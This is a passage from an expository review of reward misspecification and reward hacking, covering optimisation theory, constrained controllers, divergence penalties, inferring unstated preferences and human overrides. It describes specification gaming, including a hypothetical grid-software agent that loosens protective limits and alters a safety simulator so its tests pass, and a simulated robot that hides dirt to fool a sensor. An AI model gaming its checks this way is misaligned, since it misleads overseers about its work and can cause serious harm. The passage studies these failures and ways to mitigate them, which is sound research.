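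Skalse and colleagues admit that their definition is arguably too strict. Under it, a dishwashing robot's proxy is hackable if some policy would solve climate change and leave the dishes dirty, even though nobody worries that the robot will wash the dishes instead. They also stress that a hackable proxy may never cause harm in practice. Almost every objective in the earlier cases is hackable by this definition, including those that worked well.

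Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, use a definition better suited to comparing an optimiser with a hand-tuned system. As *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates it, a proxy that correlates with the true reward under a reference policy is hackable if the policy that maximises the proxy has a lower true reward than the reference policy. If the hand-tuned (4, 4) is the reference and square roots measure the true value, the proxy is hackable when the optimiser ends at (10, 0), but not when it has to stop at (8, 2). Skalse and colleagues would call the proxy hackable in both cases.

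### Capability and catastrophe

A better optimiser moves further along the path from (4, 4) to (10, 0). Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, argue that a capable enough optimiser could produce a result far worse than a poor trade. Their theorem covers any faulty reward that depends only on outcomes, whether or not it omits a value, and does not require the measured and omitted values to compete for a resource.

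Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe by comparing two ways of acting without information about what people want. In the first, an agent follows a policy chosen without knowledge of the world either. For instance, a humanoid robot with an untrained neural network would probably fall over. In the second, a very capable agent understands the world perfectly but maximises an arbitrary reward, and could rearrange the world into something nobody wants. They assume that the first way usually gives a much better result, and count performance as catastrophic when it falls below a chosen threshold between the two levels of performance.

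The theorem gives the least information about people's wishes that a reward function must contain to keep a fully capable agent above the threshold. In a simple version, every outcome is either safe, with a value of 1, or unsafe, with a value of 0. Each is safe with probability p, and even a capable agent can bring it about only with probability q, depending on circumstances. To achieve an average value of at least V, where V is greater than p, the proxy needs at least

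(1/q) × [V log₂(V/p) + (1 − V) log₂((1 − V)/(1 − p))] bits

The bracket is roughly the information needed to pick out a safe outcome often enough. The factor 1/q is there because that outcome may be unattainable, so the proxy needs a long list of alternatives. If p is 1%, V is one half and q is one in a million, the minimum is about 2.3 million bits (0.3 megabytes), which is less than a typical phone photograph.

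The requirement becomes impractical if safe outcomes are much rarer. Marklund and colleagues consider an agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid, where an outcome is the whole future record of requests, data and logs. They suggest that specifying one outcome might take terabytes, and that the proxy might need millions or billions of them.

They also describe how such an agent might fail. Its reward depends on how many power cuts occur and whether the code passes simulated safety tests. Most power cuts are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the limits that trigger them and alters the simulator to keep the tests passing. The grid then has fewer small power cuts but a serious risk of a huge one. The designers could forbid this trick once they knew of it, but Marklund and colleagues argue that there are too many possible tricks to list in advance.

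The result depends heavily on the assumptions that the designer fixes the reward before the agent learns about the world and never updates it, and that the agent optimises it perfectly. It also assumes that knowing the value of one outcome doesn't help predict the value of any other. This last assumption doesn't hold for people's wishes, since anyone who objects to one city-wide blackout will object to most others.

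Marklund and colleagues address this by grouping outcomes that have the same value. Learning the value of one outcome then reveals the value of everything in its group, but nothing about other groups. They argue that a safe reward could still need an enormous amount of information, but their calculation assumes that outcomes in the same group are all attainable in the same circumstances. If a capable agent can almost always find some way to keep the lights on, at least one outcome in that group is nearly always attainable. The factor 1/q then falls to about 1, and the theorem no longer implies that a safe reward needs so much information. Whether the result applies to real systems therefore depends largely on how well a reward function generalises to situations its designers never considered.

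Another theorem in the paper concerns limited capability. The agent now maximises

λ × expected proxy reward − distance from P₀

where P₀ is a mixture of the best policies available without information, and λ is the pressure to optimise. This has the same form as the penalty that keeps a chatbot close to its fine-tuned model, with λ equal to 1/β. Marklund and colleagues proved that, however little information the designer can supply, some proxy and some positive λ give a better result than the starting point. They call this "Goldilocks' Law". It requires that some of the policies in P₀ turn out better than others, and it does not tell a designer which λ to use.

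### When omission is harmless

If the missing value rises with the measured one, the optimiser improves it by accident. Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend a larger bonus in this case. But the two can stop rising together under optimisation, as in Goodhart's law, or when conditions change. For instance, elevator waits and rides might not improve together if passengers were travelling between many floors instead of mostly to the lobby.

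Omission can also be harmless if the two values do not share a resource. Suppose the budget example had separate limits of 6 for speed and 4 for comfort. A speed optimiser would stop at (6, 4), because taking staff from comfort would not increase speed. Boston's first bus project was close to this case, because school hours were fixed and the program could not save buses by changing when families got up.

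Employers sometimes create this separation deliberately. Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend giving easily measured tasks to one worker and hard-to-measure tasks to another, so that a strong bonus for the first worker does not draw effort away from the second worker's tasks. A school could have different teachers for basic skills and creative thinking. Employers can't divide the work this way when the values belong to the same act, such as the speed and care with which someone assembles a machine.

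When an omitted value and the rewarded objective use separate resources, an optimiser gains nothing by reducing the omitted value, but the value is not protected. A coding agent might still write poor documentation because nothing in its reward favours good documentation.

Stopping early also works, at least in principle. In the budget example, the best point to stop optimising speed is (6, 4). *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) gives a similar example in which a model learns from two rewards, one easier to earn but much less important. The true reward rises at first, then falls towards 0.19 as the model concentrates on the easier reward, although a better action would have earned 0.83.

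It is hard to know when to stop optimising. A designer who watches only the proxy sees steady improvement, and Skalse and colleagues point to experiments in which the true reward collapsed suddenly while the proxy kept rising. Checking the true value directly would reveal the decline, but to do that the designer needs a way to judge what the objective left out.

Slack is sometimes easier to observe. Someone who cannot measure comfort can still notice when no spare staff time is left, and can then ask what must be given up for the next gain in speed. In Louisville, the planning notes allowed buses no spare minutes before the dismissal bell, and anyone could have read that before the first bus ran. But running out of slack doesn't prove that the true value is about to fall. A system that starts at (1, 9) has no slack, but more speed would still raise its true value until it reached (5, 5).

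## How to specify an objective known to be incomplete

Designers can rarely write down everything people want from a system, but they often know the objective they wrote is incomplete. They can limit what the optimiser may do, keep it close to a system that already works, look for evidence of preferences nobody stated, or correct the objective as complaints come in. Each method relies on a different source of information about the omitted values, and fails when that information is poor.

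### Limits drawn up with building operators

One of the clearest successes for a deployed learned controller is in cooling large buildings. Many of these buildings circulate chilled water, and a chiller plant removes the heat the water picks up. Engineers usually program the plant with fixed rules, based on experience and basic physics, for when to run each machine and what temperature to aim for. In *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) tested a learned controller against such rules at two sites. The team came from DeepMind, Google and Trane, which provided the rules.

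The reward was the negative of the plant's energy use in each five-minute step. With no other requirements, the controller could maximise it by switching everything off and letting the building overheat. The researchers therefore specified comfort and safety as constraints. With Trane and the facility managers, they drew up 59 limits on the controller's actions and 24 on sensor readings, such as a maximum temperature for the chilled water.

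Every five minutes, the controller generated up to 100,000 combinations of settings that obeyed the limits on actions. Ten neural networks then predicted the energy use and sensor readings that would follow over the next 15 minutes. Where a reading had an upper limit u, the controller kept a combination only if

μ + σ ≤ u

where μ is the average prediction and σ is how much the ten networks disagree. From the combinations that remained, it usually picked the one with the lowest predicted energy use, again adding a margin for disagreement. About 5% of the time it tried a promising option that it was less sure about, in order to learn. If no combination remained, or if the controller broke a limit by too much, the plant went back to the old rules. Staff could also switch it back at any time.

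The sites were a university campus and a complex with shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic. At each, the learned controller and the old rules ran the plant on alternate days over three months. The researchers dropped the first two hours after every switch and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling demand. The learned controller used about 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other, and kept within the limits about as often as the old rules. These savings were relative to rules that engineers had tuned before the trial.

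The rules aimed for a fixed temperature in the water that carries heat away from the chillers, which left room to save energy. The learned controller often ran the cooling towers harder to make this water colder, which saved more energy in the chillers than it added in the towers. Savings were smaller when the weather was warm and demand was high, probably because the machines were then running near capacity and the controller had fewer choices. In the winning controller, a hand-written rule decided how many chillers to run, because the effects of that choice last for hours, and the learned part chose the other settings.

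Luo and colleagues treated comfort as protected when the plant kept to the managers' limits. This is weaker evidence than the opinions of the people inside, who might notice something that no limit covered, such as noise from cooling towers working harder.

Drawing up the limits was slow. Facility managers could easily recognise when something was wrong, but they struggled to list all such situations in advance, as Alexander's account of misfits would predict. It was also very hard to get them to put a number on how bad it would be to break a limit, so the researchers did not use penalties. Some limits conflicted and left the controller with no legal setting. Others were too strict. The researchers compared the two controllers' decisions, found that the old rule-based one took actions the new limits forbade, and worked with Trane to relax those limits. Comparison with a working system can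 reveal an unnecessary limit, but a missing one is harder to find, because nothing blocks the controller until somebody notices the harm.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) attributes the 13% saving to the mixed-use complex and the 9% saving to the campus. It describes the evidence as two live experiments rather than a broad, lasting rollout. Other learned controllers have run real buildings. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (2024) describes one that the Canadian company TELUS developed with the Vector Institute to cool rooms of telecommunications equipment. Another began controlling the heating, ventilation and cooling of a 15,000-square-metre building in Northern Europe in 2020, after training on a virtual copy.

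A toy experiment shows how much this method depends on a complete list. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) describes a simulated robot that has 40 steps to deal with four patches of dirt. It can carry dirt to a bin or hide it under a rug, and a sensor scores both as clean. Osei first trained a robot on the sensor's score, and it hid two patches and delivered none. Osei then added a penalty for hiding dirt and for still holding some at the end. The new robot hid nothing and delivered two patches, but it was carrying a third when time ran out.

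In this world the sensor's score always equals the dirt delivered plus the number of penalised acts, so capping those acts guarantees that the score is close to the true result. This holds because Osei built the world and knew every way to fool the sensor. Without that knowledge, constraints move the difficulty from writing a reward to writing the constraints, as *Correlated Proxies* points out.

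### Staying near a reference policy

A designer who cannot list the missing values can still penalise an optimiser for behaving very differently from an existing system. UPS did this with its position bounds, and chatbot developers do it with a penalty for diverging from the fine-tuned model. *Correlated Proxies* works out how large such a penalty needs to be.

The result applies to any proxy that has a positive correlation, r, with the true reward across the situations and actions that occur under the reference policy π₀. Average speed qualifies in ordinary traffic, because faster traffic usually means shorter commutes. For any policy π that does only things π₀ sometimes does, the researchers proved that

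[J_true(π) − J_true(π₀)]/σ_true ≥ (1/r) × {[J_proxy(π) − J_proxy(π₀)]/σ_proxy − √((1 − r²)χ²)}

The left side is the gain in true reward, and the first term in the braces is the gain in the proxy. Dividing each by σ, its standard deviation under π₀, puts them on a common scale. χ² measures how differently the two policies spend their time:

χ² = Σ μ_π(s, a)²/μ_π₀(s, a) − 1

where μ(s, a) is how often a policy is in situation s and takes action a. If the right side is above zero, the true reward must have risen.

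The formula penalises increases in rare behaviour much more than increases in common behaviour. Suppose r is 0.8 and a new policy raises the share of one action from 50% to 60%, scaling everything else down in proportion. Then χ² is 0.04, and the proxy has to rise by only 0.12 standard deviations to guarantee an improvement. If the new policy instead raises a rare action from 1% to 50%, χ² is about 24 and the proxy has to rise by about 3 standard deviations. KL divergence, the penalty that chatbot developers normally use, is 80 times larger in the second case than in the first, while χ² is 600 times larger.

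The researchers also argue that a penalty should compare the situations a policy reaches, as well as its actions, with those of the reference policy. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy gave only slightly less insulin than the reference policy at each dose, but the patient's blood sugar ended up far outside the healthy range.

They tested several penalties in simulations, including the traffic and epidemic problems from Pan and colleagues. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, where higher is better. The traffic and blood sugar figures are in thousands.

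| Policy | Traffic | Epidemic | Blood sugar | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 |
| Proxy with no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 |
| KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 |
| χ² penalty on situations and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 16.94 |
| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | – |

Training on the proxy without a penalty gave very bad results every time, but every policy trained with the χ² penalty beat its reference. In the traffic and blood sugar problems, the penalised policies achieved about 85% of the improvement that training on the true reward did. In the epidemic problem they achieved only 11%, so a policy that had to stay near the reference could not achieve most of the possible improvement.

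These results make the method look somewhat better than it would in practice, because the researchers report the best strength they tried for each penalty, and picking the best requires measuring the true reward. The theory suggests a strength of σ_proxy√(1 − r²), but r depends on the true reward too. A designer would have to estimate r by having people judge a sample of the reference policy's behaviour, and those people would have to notice the omitted value. The chatbot's "true" reward was only the score from a larger reward model.

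A hand-tuned system makes a good reference because whatever people removed from it after complaints is now rare, so a penalty for departing from the reference discourages an optimiser from bringing it back. But good ideas that nobody has tried are just as rare, so the penalty discourages them too. For example, the UPS route that ORION shortened by 30 miles would have been a poor reference. Copying drivers, as Amazon's contest asked teams to do, is the extreme form of this method and preserves the most mistakes.

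### Working out what people meant

A written reward is also evidence about what its author wanted. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed a way to use it in *Inverse Reward Design* (2017). They assume that the designer chose a reward v that worked well in the situations she had in mind. The probability that she really wants w is then

P(w | v) ∝ P(w) × P(v | w)

where P(w) is how plausible w was beforehand, and P(v | w) is high if the behaviour that v produces in those situations is good according to w.

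Suppose the designer of the errand program tested it only on trips without groceries. On those trips, a penalty of zero for spoiled food and a penalty of 60 minutes lead to the same routes, so her reward, which counts only driving time, is no evidence that she doesn't mind spoiled food. On the first trip with ice cream, the program might assign a probability of one in four to the 60-minute penalty. Shopping before work then means 40 minutes of driving plus an expected penalty of 15 minutes, a total of 55, compared with 46 for shopping afterwards. The program therefore schedules the shopping last, as it would for any probability above one in ten.

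"Inverse Reward Design" gives the example of a robot that encounters lava when its designer had considered only grass and dirt. In simulations, a cautious planner avoided the lava because the written reward was not a reliable guide to it. The same caution could keep the robot off a harmless new surface. The method also needs some way to represent the missing value, so it can't make an errand program cautious about spoiled food if the program records only stops and minutes.

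Mechergui and Sreedharan argue in *Expectation Alignment* that a supervisor's mistaken beliefs can make it impossible for any single reward to be right both in the world as she imagines it and in the real one. In their example, a robot has two switches, one leading to a safe state and the other to an unsafe one, and the supervisor has confused them. Any reward that looks right to her will therefore lead to the unsafe state. They propose inferring the outcomes she expects, because these stay the same when her beliefs are corrected. If she believes her reward will take the robot through some state, she can't have meant to forbid that state, and the robot can ask her about other states. This requires the robot to know what she believes and assumes that she can work out the consequences of her own reward.

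The way people have left their surroundings can also be evidence of what they care about. Rohin Shah and colleagues developed this idea in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (2019). One of their examples is an intact vase in a room where people have been moving about. If the people in the room had not cared about the vase, somebody would probably have broken it by now. The method uses the histories that could have led to the present state to infer which preferences make that state likely.

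Suppose an owner who doesn't care about the vase has an even chance of knocking it over each time he crosses the room, while one who cares always walks round it. After ten crossings, the vase is 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as likely to be intact if he cares as if he doesn't. After one crossing it is only twice as likely, so a robot that arrives on the day he moves in learns almost nothing from the vase.

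Shah and colleagues tested the method in small simulated worlds, and gave the program a model of how each world worked. In a real house or depot, the program could infer a preference where there was only neglect. A box might stand in a hallway for a year because the owner wants it there, or because nobody has had time to move it. Old school timetables pose the same problem, since they may reflect what families wanted or only which families had their complaints heard.

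### Correcting the objective over time

After proving that incomplete objectives can become arbitrarily harmful, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offered two remedies within the same model. The first is to hold every omitted attribute at its starting level. The robot can then improve the measured attributes only by using slack or by trading them against each other. If the proxy assigns those attributes exactly the value people do, any gain in the proxy is an equal gain in true utility. In the budget example, the optimiser would stop at (6, 4), the best point on its path. But the robot has to know which attributes to hold fixed, and the omitted ones are missing from its objective. Limiting the robot's overall effect on the world might protect them, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect that to be hard to do reliably.

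The second remedy is to let people change the proxy at regular intervals. In the worst case this doesn't help, because a robot could destroy a large amount of comfort for a tiny gain in speed before anyone looked. The only safe choice would then be to switch it off at once. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that the robot wastes nothing, so that it reduces an omitted attribute only to free resources for a measured one. They define the sensitivity of attribute i as

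(∂U/∂sᵢ)/(∂C/∂sᵢ)

which is how much utility a little more of the attribute adds for each unit of the shared resource it uses. If the proxy includes the most sensitive attributes, a small enough step towards a higher proxy score also raises the true utility. The person then checks again which attributes matter most.

The result can depend on how often she checks. Suppose a transport system starts with 2 units of speed and 8 of comfort, which is worth 4.24. Extra speed would add more value than extra comfort, so she tells the optimiser to raise speed. If she checks after every unit, she will stop at 5 units of each, worth 4.47. If she checks after four units, the system will have 6 of speed and 4 of comfort, slightly past the best point. If she checks after eight, it will have 10 of speed and no comfort, worth 3.16. Minnesota's cap on ramp waits was a correction of this kind, but it came about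 thirty years after the state first tested its meters.

Combining the two remedies leads to the best possible outcome in the model. At each step the proxy contains the attributes with the highest and lowest sensitivities, and all other attributes stay fixed. The robot shifts resources between the two until all sensitivities are equal. This works if utility and the resource limit are smooth and have the right curvature, and if the person always knows which attributes matter most. The remedy therefore suits a designer who knows about comfort but can't fit it into the objective, and it helps one who has never thought of comfort only if the checks include someone who will complain about discomfort.

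### When people overrule the optimiser

An override is a correction to a single decision. The cooling trials had automatic and manual overrides, but Luo and colleagues do not report how much these changed energy use or discomfort. Businesses provide better measurements of the effects of overrides.

In 2020, Saravanan Kesavan and Tarun Kushwaha reported a field experiment at a car parts retailer where merchants could overrule a data-driven tool. The overrides reduced profit by almost 6% overall, but they increased profit for products whose sales were still growing and reduced it for established and declining ones. The merchants may have known things about newer products that had not yet appeared in the sales data.

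In *Discretion in Hiring* (2018), Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li studied firms that introduced a computerised test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. Employees hired afterwards stayed about 15% longer. Managers who more often hired against the test's recommendations had employees who left sooner. The researchers concluded that many of these exceptions reflected bias or poor judgement rather than extra knowledge about the applicants.

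Both studies are good evidence that people often overrule a tool too readily when its objective matches their own. They are much weaker evidence about omitted values, because they measure overrides by profit or length of employment. A manager who hires someone for kindness to customers will look mistaken if the only measure is how long the employee stays. The Shanghai delivery study had the same limitation, since it measured only couriers' time.

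A company could learn more by asking people to record a reason whenever they overrule a system. If drivers keep recording that a bulky package blocked the van, the objective needs a term for package size. If the reasons are vague and the results are worse, the company can restrict overrides for that kind of decision.

### How people write reward functions

All these methods start from something a person has written. Knox and colleagues had found that researchers in autonomous driving adjust their rewards by trial and error. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) examined this practice through computational experiments and a study of experts at work. It found that people can fit a reward too closely to the learning algorithm they test it on, so that it performs badly when somebody changes the algorithm or its settings.

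They also found that experts tend to score each action by how good it seems at that moment, whereas a learning program maximises the total score over time. Suppose a designer gives a delivery robot 10 points for handing over a parcel and 1 point for every minute it holds the parcel upright, because both seem good. A robot that delivers in two minutes gets 12 points, while one that stands still for half an hour holding the parcel upright gets 30.

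People without training in AI have similar difficulties. Rani, Booth and Sreedharan (2025), in *Goals vs. Rewards*, showed 15 people videos of simple robot tasks. For three tasks, each person specified what the robot should do, once as a goal, by listing the facts that should be true at the end, and once as a reward, by filling in a table of points. Only 18% of the goals would have produced the behaviour in the video, compared with 47% of the rewards. The most common mistake with goals was to include an intermediate step, such as the robot holding a suitcase that it later puts down.

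When five other people saw videos that showed more clearly which facts had stopped being true, 73% of their goals and 67% of their rewards were correct. Participants in the first study still found goals easier than rewards and took about 82 seconds to write a goal, compared with 149 for a reward.

Rani and colleagues had expected people to specify too little, but people more often specified too much. In the first study, 36% of rewards were correct but contained unnecessary points, while 9% were correct but also allowed other behaviour. These results provide little evidence about omitted values, though, because each task had only six or seven facts and the form listed them all, so nobody could forget a value.

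Language models can now do some of the trial and error in designing rewards. *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated humanoid robot that had to walk behind a package and push it gently to a target. The robot kicked or threw the package instead, both under a reward written by people and under one from Eureka, an earlier automated method. Eureka revises its rewards using numerical results, which are much the same whether the robot pushes the package gently or sends it through the air.

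The new system has a model watch videos of the robot, rate each part of the task, describe what went wrong and rewrite the reward. On four humanoid tasks, it followed instructions better than Eureka and completed the tasks about as often. Another language model did the final rating, so the two models may share blind spots. The instructions had asked for a gentle push, so the system recovered a requirement that was stated there but missing from the reward code, which is easier than finding one missing from both.

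### Several tests, or less trust in the reward

Anyone who writes a single reward must decide how much of one quality to trade for another. *Test-driven Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Control*, by Yu, Wu and Ke, replaces that reward with several tests of a whole run. Some tests are pass or fail, and others measure progress. To compare two runs, the program first counts how many tests each has passed. If the counts are equal, it ranks the run that passed the tests other runs have most often failed higher. If the runs are still tied, it uses the measurements. The program learns a reward from many such comparisons, much as chatbot developers learn one from people's choices.

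In one task, a simulated two-legged robot had to run while staying upright and keeping its torso above a certain height. The standard reward gave height three times the weight of uprightness, yet the robot trained on it stayed upright but ran too low. With separate tests, the robot met both requirements and ran about as fast, although its movements were less steady. Across several simulated tasks, the tests generally did at least as well as the standard rewards.

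Pass marks help when an objective is incomplete because higher speed earns no extra reward once a run passes every test. This reduces the incentive to take resources from comfort but doesn't prevent it. In the budget example, a test that requires at least 5 units of speed accepts both (5, 5) and (10, 0). Tests and rubrics also leave out whatever their authors leave out, as the tests did for the coding agents.

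Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, keeps a single reward but gives it less weight where it seems unreliable. The program ranks each action by

μ/(1 + λ(ασ_m + βσ_h))

where μ is the action's estimated value, σ_m is how much several learned estimates disagree, σ_h is how much human raters disagree, and λ, α and β set the strength of the discount. If the whole uncertainty term is 2, an action worth 10 falls to 3.3. An action worth 6 with an uncertainty term of 0.2 falls only to 5, so the program prefers it. The formula needs positive values. An action worth −10 would rise to −3.3, which makes an uncertain disaster look better than a certain small loss.

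Singha tested the method in a grid with three traps that gave high rewards but were not the goal, using simulated raters with varying opinions instead of people. Over the last 100 episodes, a standard learning program visited the traps about 4,290 times, while a program using the method visited them 274 times, or 94% less often. Its average reward was also lower, at 1.2 compared with 166. Singha interprets the lower reward as a sign that the program was avoiding the traps. But reaching the goal was worth 10, so the low average leaves it unclear how well the program did its task.

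The method assumes that a reward is most uncertain where it is most wrong. This is plausible for flattery, which some raters like and others don't, but it fails when everyone overlooks the same thing. If all the raters approve of the shortest errand route because none of them considers that the ice cream will melt, they don't disagree, so the method applies no discount and the program shops before work.
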